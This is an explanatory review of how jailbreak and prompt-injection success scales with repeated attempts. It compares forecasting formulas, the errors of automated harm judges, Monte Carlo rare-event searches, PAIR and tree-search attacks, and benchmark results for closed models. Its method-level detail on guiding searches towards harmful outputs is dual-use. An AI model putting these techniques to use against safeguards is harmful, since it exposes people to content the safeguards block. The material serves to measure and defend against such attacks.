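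Halder and colleagues tested their formula by adding text from two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to harmful requests. They call this prompt injection, although the user is the attacker. Success on small open models followed the power law without the added text, but the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply towards faster success when the text was added. The curve for a stronger OpenAI model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a straight line even under attack. They conclude that the exponential term appears when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training.

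If they are right, a sufficiently strong attack changes how the risk grows with the number of attempts. Under a pure power law, an attacker gains less and less from each extra attempt and may never break every request. But if every request has at least a probability p_min of being broken on each attempt, the attacker can expect to break them all within a small multiple of 1/p_min attempts.

### An exponent that drifts

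*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that neither formula is quite right. It borrows from the physics of glassy materials, in which a system must cross a barrier to move from one state to another. Here the barrier separates refusing from helping. Part of its height depends on the request, and part changes with each variation of the prompt. Averaging over the variations gives each request an effective barrier E = −log p, so a p of 1% corresponds to a barrier of 4.6 and a p of 0.1% to one of 6.9.

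Biroli assumes that these barriers follow a bell curve across requests, with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of requests that resist N attempts is then the average of exp(−N e^(−E)) over the bell curve. For large N this comes to approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ [1 / √(1 + W)] × exp(−(W² + 2W) / (2s²))

where W is the solution of W × e^W = s² × N × e^(−m). The slope of the curve on a log plot, which is constant under a power law, is now

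ν(N) = W/s² + W / (2(1 + W)²)

At very large N it keeps rising, roughly as log(N)/s², because a bell curve of barriers contains far fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Success therefore speeds up relative to the power law as N grows.

To check this, Biroli made 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and sampled one answer to each variation. The exponents below are for Qwen2.5 7B, with HarmBench's judge scoring the answers. The forecasts come from a separate test with at most 100 variations per request.

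| Attempts (N) | Measured exponent | Biroli's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by a factor of 1.7 at an exponent of 0.24, and by a factor of 4.5 at an exponent of 0.65. The formula of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the first 100 attempts, gave exponents between 0.13 and 0.28 over the same range.

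Biroli also compared forecasts out to 10,000 attempts on two Qwen models. With the main judge, the new formula's estimate of the share still resisting was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other for the Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be too low, and so did Hughes and colleagues for the models they broke most often. An exponent that rises with N would make forecasts too low.

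Biroli attributes the exponential term to the small size of real test sets. The measured curve for 400 requests is the average of 400 exponentials. Once attempts have succeeded on all but the hardest request, which has success probability p_min per attempt, the share of requests without a success falls as (1 − p_min)^N / 400. Every finite test set has a hardest request, so every curve eventually bends into an exponential unless that request has p = 0. Biroli drew smaller subsets from the 400 requests and found that the bend came later as the subsets grew, which fits this explanation and is hard to reconcile with a fixed floor in the model.

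Small test sets could also explain why Halder and colleagues saw the bend only under strong attack. A stronger attack raises p for the hardest request too, so the bend appears at a smaller N. On a well-protected model, the bend may appear only at a larger N than the experiment tested. There may still be a real floor, but a bend in one test set of a few hundred requests isn't enough to establish one.

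Biroli's results come from only five models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters each, and only two of them had the long runs. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a customer of a closed model can't do. A smaller test of random changes to the prompt's letters, on one Qwen model, produced the same kind of distribution with different parameter values.

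### The judge's share of the curve

A judge's false alarms can make the success rate per attempt appear to have a floor when it has none. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a request that never succeeds looks like one with p = 0.001. After 10,000 attempts at each request, a completely safe model would appear to have given harmful answers to almost all of them.

In the worked example, such a judge has the same effect as the 0.1% floor on p. The measured ASR@1,000 would be 96.1% when the true figure was 89.4%, and a reader could not tell from the curve whether the judge or a real floor had raised it.

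False alarms from the judge seem to explain some of Biroli's own data. In the test on Qwen2.5 3B with up to 100 variations per request, the main judge, a small model called Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful. HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3% of the same answers. Biroli also labelled 500 answers from the long run by hand. After weighting for how common each kind of answer was, 14% of Granite's flags were right, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 answers that only Granite flagged were harmful. The early bend in the Granite curve, at roughly 100 attempts, therefore comes largely from the judge. Halder and colleagues also used a small model, Mistral 7B, as their judge, so false alarms may account for part of their exponential term too.

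Judges also miss harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both of Biroli's judges had passed, 3 were harmful. The long run contained 3.8 million such answers, so the judges may have missed about 120,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 harmful answers that at least one judge flagged. That estimate rests on only three cases, and Biroli counted partial and degraded answers as harmful. Missed harmful answers make p look smaller and delay measured success, while false alarms on hard requests push measured success towards 100% regardless of what the model does.

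*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also measured false alarms. It ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share. Other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection from these answers. They would do much better on all answers, since most are obvious refusals, but a search that stops at the first flagged answer succeeds only if that answer is really harmful.

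In one comparison in that study, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were right, and the lowest afterward. This rough correction suits a search that stops at its first flag, but the researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 22% of flags were right and the errors were independent, five flags would contain at least one real success 71% of the time. The errors don't appear to be independent on the hardest requests, because nearly all the flags on those requests in Biroli's audit were false.

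The criticism applies less to Hughes and colleagues, who reviewed every flagged answer by hand, than to Feng and colleagues, whose "true" success rates come from automatic judges. For random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1,000 was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other, a gap several times the average error of the forecasts.

A cruder check can overstate success much more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on all of them when a program looked only for typical refusal phrases, on 50% when a language model judged the responses, and on about 42% when people read them informally. Because false positives raise the measured success rate, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each judge's false-positive rate alongside its accuracy.

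Some judges give different verdicts when shown the same answer more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes mistakes that come from chance, but a judge that consistently misreads an answer will repeat its mistake. Using different judges doesn't fully solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, panels of judges were almost unanimous about some requests but still disagreed with the human labels.

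### Which disagreements matter to a defender

A developer who has made 100 attempts per request can estimate the success rate at 1,000 without settling which formula is right. Feng and colleagues' forecasts at that range are usually within a few points, and a better judge would improve the estimate more than a better curve would. The serious mistakes at this range are assuming that every request has the average p, which greatly overstates success, and assuming that requests with no successful attempts so far will never have one, which understates it.

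For a model that attackers break often, it matters little which formula is right, even at 10,000 attempts. The developer has the same problem whether the prediction is that 4% or 2% of requests will still resist. The available data barely distinguish the formulas when a model rarely fails. Biroli also ran 200 HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5 3B, and 135 of them resisted all 1,950 attempts when a success required both judges to agree. Under that requirement, every formula forecast the share still resisting to within about 10%. The formulas would diverge at much larger budgets, but there were no data at those budgets to check them against.

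The most important disagreement is whether some of the hardest requests have p = 0 or just a tiny p. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a request with p = 0, but if p is merely tiny, the model's refusals only delay the attacker, and a limit on attempts has to provide the rest of the protection. In Biroli's long runs, about 40 of the 400 requests never succeeded when both judges had to agree. But 10,000 straight failures are compatible with any p up to about 0.03%, so those requests could still succeed within 100,000 attempts.

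ASR@N is an average, and neither it nor the fitted exponents show which requests are hard. Biroli points out that if the average barrier stays the same, a wider spread makes a model safer against very large budgets but weaker against small ones, because some requests become extremely hard while others become easy. A developer would accept this if the hardest requests were about biological weapons and the easiest were about rude jokes, but not if it were the other way round. Feng and colleagues also caution that α and β are specific to a test set, attack and judge, so a developer can't apply them to a new set of requests.

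Better data could distinguish between the explanations. If p has a real floor, the curve should bend at about the same N regardless of the size of the test set, whereas under Biroli's explanation the bend would move to larger N as the test set grows. A constant exponent between 100 and 10,000 attempts would favour the Beta distribution, and a steadily rising one would favour the bell curve of barriers. Both comparisons need thousands of requests, and people would have to check the flagged answers to the hardest ones.

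Such a test can make more attempts at some requests than at others. Feng and colleagues calculated that, with 10,000 attempts in their simulated case, making about 10 at each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α. Short runs like these can measure the overall distribution, but only long runs on the requests where attempts keep failing can show whether p is zero for any of them.

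## Monte Carlo search guided by a score

An attacker who repeats a request learns only whether each attempt succeeded. If they can also score how close each failure came to success, they can focus later attempts near the best ones. Physicists and engineers have long used this idea to study rare events such as equipment failures. Their tools are Monte Carlo methods, which answer questions by drawing random samples.

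A harmless example is getting a model to write an unusually long answer, say 1,000 words. The score can be the answer's length, which is easy to compute and measures partial progress, since a 300-word answer is closer to the goal than a 100-word one.

### A target that rewards the score

The search needs a target distribution, which states how often each answer should come up. A common choice multiplies the model's own probability by a reward for the property:

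π(y) = P(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here P(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and a smaller β gives the score more weight. Z is the sum of P(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula includes P(y), the search still favours text the model would plausibly write.

Suppose a model writes answers of only three lengths, and the reward doubles with every 100 words:

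| Answer length | Model's probability | Reward factor | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 90% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 300 words | 9.9% | 8 | 21.9% |
| 1,000 words | 0.1% | 1,024 | 28.3% |

The share of the longest answers rises from one in a thousand to more than one in four. Rejection sampling is the extreme case, where the reward factor is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for all others.

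Sampling from this target directly is impractical because the model picks one token at a time, but the reward depends on the finished answer. Computing Z would also require scoring every answer the model could write.

### Metropolis–Hastings

Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published a way round this problem in 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. The algorithm starts from a current answer, y. A proposal rule, q, produces a changed answer, y′, and the algorithm accepts the change with probability

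A = min{1, [π(y′) × q(y | y′)] / [π(y) × q(y′ | y)]}

If the algorithm accepts the proposal, y′ becomes the current answer; otherwise, y stays and counts again in the sequence. The algorithm then makes another proposal. Each answer in the sequence depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain and the method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

Both π(y′) and π(y) contain Z, so it cancels and nobody has to compute it. The two q terms correct for proposals that are easier to make in one direction than in the other. Multiplying the probability of being at y by the probability of moving to y′ gives

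π(y) × q(y′ | y) × A = min{π(y) × q(y′ | y), π(y′) × q(y | y′)}

Swapping y and y′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so for any two answers, the chain moves from y to y′ as often as from y′ to y. Once the chain has reached the target distribution, it therefore stays there.

The simplest proposal is to ask the model again and take whatever it writes. Then q(y′ | y) is just P(y′), and the acceptance probability becomes

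A = min{1, [P(y′) e^(r(y′)/β) × P(y)] / [P(y) e^(r(y)/β) × P(y′)]} = min{1, e^((r(y′) − r(y))/β)}

The model's probabilities cancel, leaving only the difference in scores, so anyone with black-box access can run this version. In the example, the chain always accepts a move from 100 words to 300 and accepts the reverse move a quarter of the time.

However, this version doesn't find any answer faster than plain repetition would. Every proposal is an ordinary attempt, so the chain in the example takes an average of 1,000 steps to reach its first 1,000-word answer. It then stays on that answer for about 395 steps, because it rejects nearly all the shorter ones. Long answers therefore fill 28% of the chain (395 steps out of 1,395). An attacker who needs only one success would stop at the first long answer and gain nothing from the repeats.

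### Changing part of an answer

To save attempts, the next proposal has to stay close to an answer that scored well. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, do this for machine translation. Their program picks a random position in the current translation, keeps everything before it and has the model write the rest again. The model's probabilities still cancel. The part before the cut is the same in both texts, and the probability of each new ending appears once in the target and once in the proposal. If the current text has n tokens and the new one has n′, what remains is

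A = min{1, e^((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × n/n′}

The factor n/n′ is there because a longer text has more possible cutting points, so the program is less likely to pick any particular one.

Faria and colleagues tested the method on two open models with 7 billion parameters, translating between English and German and between English and Russian. Average translation quality, measured by automatic metrics, kept rising as the chain grew longer. With ordinary sampling, drawing more samples doesn't change the average quality.

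In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of proposal to make a small model that writes children's stories produce hard-to-read text. Their score was the automated readability index, which is calculated from letters per word and words per sentence. They increased the reward in ten steps so that each part of the chain began near its new target. From about 8 million completions, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach with a similar number of tokens.

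Many of the most extreme stories were nonsense in which one syllable was repeated dozens of times, which the formula treats as a very long word. A guided search looks for whatever scores highly, including text that does so only because the score is flawed. If the score came from an automatic judge of harm, the same search would lead towards text that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

Dorman and colleagues point out that their method needs only completions, so researchers could run it through a standard API. This works with a model that will continue any text the user supplies. A chat model normally starts each answer from the beginning, so the user would also need a way to write the opening of the answer, which the provider can allow or refuse.

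### Power sampling

The score can also be the model's own probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, set out to improve answers to maths, coding and science questions without further training. Their target is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α greater than 1:

π(y) = P(y)^α / Z

With α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model's only possible outputs are "ab" with probability 0.44 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.28 each. At temperature 0.5, the model usually starts with "b" because the two outputs that begin with "b" have a combined probability of 0.56. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probability of each whole output before adding them up. Outputs starting with "a" then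 have a total weight of 0.194, against 0.157 for those starting with "b", so a sample usually starts with "a", as the most likely output does.

The probabilities no longer cancel completely. With fresh samples from the model as proposals, the acceptance probability is

A = min{1, (P(y′) / P(y))^(α − 1)}

so the method needs log-probabilities. Karan and Du build an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they make ten proposals that cut the text at a random point and rewrite it from there. For a typical maths answer, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing it once.

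On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, reached 78.5%. On a coding test, power sampling raised Phi-3.5-mini's score from 21.3% to 73.2%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths scored 13.4%. Lowering the temperature alone produced roughly three quarters of each of power sampling's gains.

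Talwar, Nemeth and Moss challenged the explanation for these gains in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026). They argue that, with realistic amounts of computing, the samplers never get close to the power distribution and just move toward likely text. As α rose, the Metropolis–Hastings chains accepted almost nothing except more likely text, and then got stuck.

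Talwar and colleagues compare accuracy using a later version of power sampling, which generates many answers in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. In one run with 64 parallel answers, the final texts had only six different beginnings. As a simple alternative, the researchers generated 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. On MATH500, this method scored within about one percentage point of the later version on all three models. The researchers give no accuracy figures for Karan and Du's original sampler, so their evidence against it is how its chains behaved.

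They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. This gave the best results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but did worse than the parallel sampler on maths problems with Phi-3.5-mini. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into giving very short answers after this training, because a text with fewer tokens tends to have a higher total probability. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can also lower scores when the final answer comes from a vote among eight samples. It did so in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points, because it concentrated probability on a few dominant answers.

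Searching for likely text is usually the wrong strategy for an attacker. Suppose a model gives one refusal with a probability of 99.9% and one harmful answer with a probability of 0.1%. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power changes the odds in favour of refusing from about a thousand to one to about a trillion to one. The attacker's odds are even worse if the 0.1% is spread over many wordings, because each wording's smaller probability shrinks even more when raised to the fourth power. Refusals also tend to be short, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

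An attacker generally can't rely on the model's own probability as a score, and needs a separate measure of harm. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It compared ordinary sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial answers at each step, on 128 harmful requests. Beam search found harmful answers to slightly fewer requests than sampling on five of eight open models, and to slightly more on the other three.

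### Reaching a rare event in stages

Sequential Monte Carlo uses a score to break one rare event into several more common ones. Take a series of rising thresholds for the length of an answer, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K. An answer longer than the last threshold is also longer than all the others, so

P(length > L_K) = P(length > L₁) × P(length > L₂ | length > L₁) × … × P(length > L_K | length > L_(K−1))

A probability of one in a million can be the product of six stages of one in ten.

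The search begins with, say, 1,000 ordinary samples and sets the first threshold at the length that 100 of them exceed. It keeps only those 100 and starts a short Metropolis–Hastings chain from each. The chains propose small changes, accept only results above the threshold, and bring the population back up to 1,000. The search then uses the longest tenth to set the second threshold and repeats the process.

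Six stages take 1,000 samples plus five refills of 900, or 5,500 in total. If all the samples were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million samples to match that, and 5,500 direct samples would have a 0.55% chance of including at least one success. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the new samples resemble the survivors they came from.

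The method requires a process that can restart from an intermediate state with fresh randomness (*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, 2026) and a score that ranks samples by how close they are to the event (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Developers can use such methods to estimate failure rates, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a closely related one for this purpose.

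### Searching prompts for runaway answers

Customers of a closed model can always make small changes to a prompt, even though they often can't restart an answer from the middle. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes in a method called RARETRAP, which needs only replies from the target model. The method uses a small open model to translate a point in a 200-dimensional space into a prompt of about 40 tokens. Metropolis–Hastings then proposes neighbouring prompts by making small moves of the point, which change some of the tokens.

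The researchers looked for two wasteful behaviours, very long output (at least 20,000 tokens) and endless repetition (a repetition score of at least 0.99 out of 1). They tested ten open models for each behaviour, using two ways of generating prompts, and found prompts that caused the behaviour in all 40 tests.

RARETRAP first tried 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them triggered the behaviour, it reported the share that did and stopped, because no stages were needed. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests, which therefore took only 200 evaluations each. The other tests took between 1,900 and 3,700.

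Eshra and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for long output only:

| Model and reasoning effort | Output length | Estimated probability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |

For Sonnet at high effort, the threshold for the longest tenth of outputs rose from 878 tokens in the first population to 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth, about a third of outputs reached 20,000 tokens. Sampling 3,700 independent prompts would have produced an average of 1.2 outputs that long, with a 71% chance of at least one. An attacker who wanted a single runaway answer from either closed model would therefore probably have got it by direct sampling with the same budget. The stages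 would help much more with a one-in-a-million event.

In four comparisons on open models, the average RARETRAP estimate agreed with direct sampling, but the researchers haven't validated the method for much rarer events. The estimates also depend on how the program generates prompts, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see the behaviour. Changing the small model that translates positions into tokens sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of about 100.

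### When every failure looks the same

Length is close to an ideal score for this kind of search. Any two outputs can be compared, and a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a sensible starting point for finding one that produces 20,000. Harmful content lacks this structure. If a judge gives 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to a refusal, a population of 1,000 refusals has no top tenth to keep. In a Metropolis–Hastings chain, the score difference between two refusals is zero, so the acceptance ratio is e⁰ = 1 (ignoring any correction for length), and the chain moves among refusals with no guidance toward a harmful answer. If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance, the search can't divide that into more likely stages, so it reduces to repeated sampling.

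A finer score helps only if it reflects real progress. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) also used a judge that scored the same prompt differently on two calls. If a noisy judge grades 1,000 equivalent refusals, the top tenth score highest by chance, so searching near them gains nothing.

Researchers who estimate rare failures face the same problem. *SCARCE* (2026) states that no single number naturally measures the distance to a jailbreak. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoothly varying stand-in when the property of interest is almost always zero. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that training a model to provide this stand-in requires examples of success, which ordinary sampling rarely yields.

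An attacker could instead score prompts by their probability of success per attempt, since a prompt that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is an improvement on one that succeeds once in a million. But the two look identical after 1,000 refusals. Telling them apart takes roughly 100,000 attempts, which already gives the better prompt a good chance of succeeding. Comparing prompts this way is practical only once some of them succeed fairly often.

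*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to a story model without safety training and to models that refuse. The method writes many answers in parallel, groups the partial texts at intervals, and makes more copies of those in promising groups. It also tracks how much each copy should count in the final estimate.

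With one prompt, the small story model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 direct samples. When a toxicity score guided the copying, 97% of the final stories were toxic. This version needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling to estimate the original probability with the same precision, but that wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wants a toxic story.

On Llama 3.1 8B, which has safety training, the same approach achieved far less. The table shows the share of samples that were harmful:

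| Type of request | Direct sampling | Guided by harm score | Guided by internal signals, then harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.97% | 2.90% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 1.45% | 2.33% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.49% | 0.61% |

The harm score alone roughly doubled the rate for illegal goods and lowered it for the other two. The exact shares are uncertain because the guided runs used only 1,024 samples each, with five runs per setting, but the contrast with the story model is very large. This is probably because a story can turn nasty gradually, whereas a refusal ends within a sentence or two, leaving the search no partial progress to build on. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since the models and tasks also differed in other ways. Customers of a closed model couldn't use the signals in the last column, because they come from inside the model.

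Lin and colleagues got better results by exploring openings that the model rarely chooses. Their system branches through possible answers, has a judge grade several continuations of each branch, and returns first to the most promising ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling with the same number of tokens. The gain was smaller on most of the other models, and on Gemma 3 4B the rate rose only from 32.0% to 34.4%. The system needs token probabilities and control over how an answer begins. Log-probabilities could also help an attacker rank refusals, because the probability of a helpful opening can differ even when two refusals are identical.

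No published work appears to show that MCMC over outputs can elicit prohibited content from a current closed model. Lin and colleagues searched over outputs for prohibited content, but they used tree search on open models. Eshra and colleagues used MCMC on closed models, but they searched over prompts and measured length.

### Rewriting prompts with another model

A more practical approach is to have a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes PAIR, an early example from 2023, in which one model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises its attempt. As in Metropolis–Hastings, there is a current prompt, a proposed change and a judgement of the result. The attacking model can also use information that a single score leaves out. Two refusals may both score zero, but if one gives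 a reason, the attacking model can revise the prompt to address it. Its knowledge of how people phrase requests also makes its proposals better than random changes.

The resemblance is loose. The attacking model doesn't calculate the probability of each proposal or of its reverse, and nothing in the procedure balances movement in the two directions. The procedure has no stated target distribution and no guarantee of covering all the prompts that might work. The search may keep returning to a few strategies and miss a simple one, so how well it works on a particular model has to be tested by experiment.

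This also limits what a developer can learn from a failed search. If a model refuses a fixed prompt in a hundred independent attempts, the developer can put an upper limit on the prompt's probability of success per attempt. The developer can't do the same for the next rewrite after a hundred refused ones, because each rewrite depends on the replies before it and has its own probability of success.

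## What repeated attempts achieve against current closed models

Much of the evidence so far comes from open models, or from closed ones that are several generations old. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested newer closed models by sending 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through an API. The requests covered ten areas, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety.

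An open model with its refusals removed ran most of the attacks. In tree search, this model wrote several versions of a prompt, a scorer graded the replies, and the search continued from the best versions for up to three rounds. PAIR, which revises a prompt after each refusal, ran for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams, for at most 96 prompts per request. The persuasion attack rewrote the request once as a persuasive appeal and got no feedback. Fixed obfuscation disguised the request in six preset ways and sent each version once.

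| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% (667 of 7,826) | 5.0% (393 of 7,826) | 8.8% (685 of 7,826) |
| PAIR | 7.7% (333 of 4,346) | 4.7% (177 of 3,766) | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% (235 of 7,826) | 0.4% (33 of 7,826) | 7.6% (597 of 7,826) |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not run |

The rows count attempts differently. A whole tree search or PAIR run counts as one attempt, however many prompts it sent, so those rates are for short searches, not single prompts. For fixed obfuscation, each disguise counts as a separate attempt. The 80 successes on Opus 4.8 therefore came from at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the 7,826. Tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests, although the percentages in the table differ by a factor of fifty.

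Franco concludes that obfuscation alone no longer works against leading models. The data support this when each disguise is tried once. But the study didn't include thousands of random variations of each request, as Hughes and colleagues' did, so its results don't show how well these models would resist that many attempts.

About half of the successful tree searches worked in the first round (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These totals differ from the 393 and 685 in the main results, so the shares are approximate. Franco infers that further refinement helps an attacker little. But the searches were limited to three rounds, so the experiment mostly shows that easy requests succeed first.

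### How far the numbers depend on the test

After each attack, five judge models from five companies reviewed every answer the scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a success only if at least four rated it harmful. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while the others confirmed between 58% and 67%. The success rate depended heavily on how many votes were required. For tree search and persuasion combined, the rate on Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough, 5.8% if four were required and 1.4% if all five were.

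Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when three or more were needed. The panel could remove the scorer's false alarms but couldn't catch answers the scorer had missed, because it never saw them. Nobody has checked the results by hand on a large scale.

Franco also used different attacking models, Qwen3 32B against Fable 5 and, some months later, the newer Qwen3.8 27B against Fable 5.1. Qwen3.8 27B also scored the replies in the tree search. Part of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may therefore come from a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should help about equally with every method, whereas the rate rose 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search. That isn't conclusive, because an attacker's writing skill may matter most when it has only one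 try. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question, and defends only the direction of the change, not its size.

Fable 5 also returned empty replies to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search to these empty replies. An empty reply is still a failed attempt for an attacker, so the lower figure in the table is the better guide to how much work an attack takes.

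The rates vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, where both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. For someone with a single aim, only the rate for that subject matters, and they can choose the model that is weakest on it.

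### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Developers give some results by number of attempts in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Most of these results are for prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions for the model, rather than for users asking for harmful content.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, so some scenarios must be far harder than others.

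Newer models do much better on Gray Swan's current benchmark, which goes up to 15 attempts. The table combines results from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026, 28 scenarios) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026, 37 scenarios). The last column is calculated from the one-attempt rate and is rough for the Claude models, because their rates are so low that rounding matters.

| Model | Scenarios | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all scenarios were equally hard |
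|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between the two cards. The September version of the test has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic also ran it with blocking classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore come from different tests. In the September version, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of the non-Claude models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the other non-Claude models were between 24% and 53%.

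Gray Swan collected these attacks in public competitions and kept those that worked on several models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks designed for a particular model would make it look worse. The benchmark therefore measures how well existing attacks carry over to a new model. It doesn't show what a persistent attacker could develop against that model.

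Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, come closer to that. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the new one. The September card reports results for the existing attacker and for a stronger one with longer training, with and without probes, which are extra checks on the material that the model reads:

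| Model and attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, existing attacker | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, existing attacker | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 0.4% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

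Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios on Fable 5.1 and none on Opus 5. An attacker with 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once, whether each attempt has a 57% or a 13% chance of success. The probes were much more effective against the existing attacker because they pushed many scenarios below roughly one success in 200. Reporting only the share of successful attempts can therefore make a safeguard look much more useful than it would be against someone who keeps trying.

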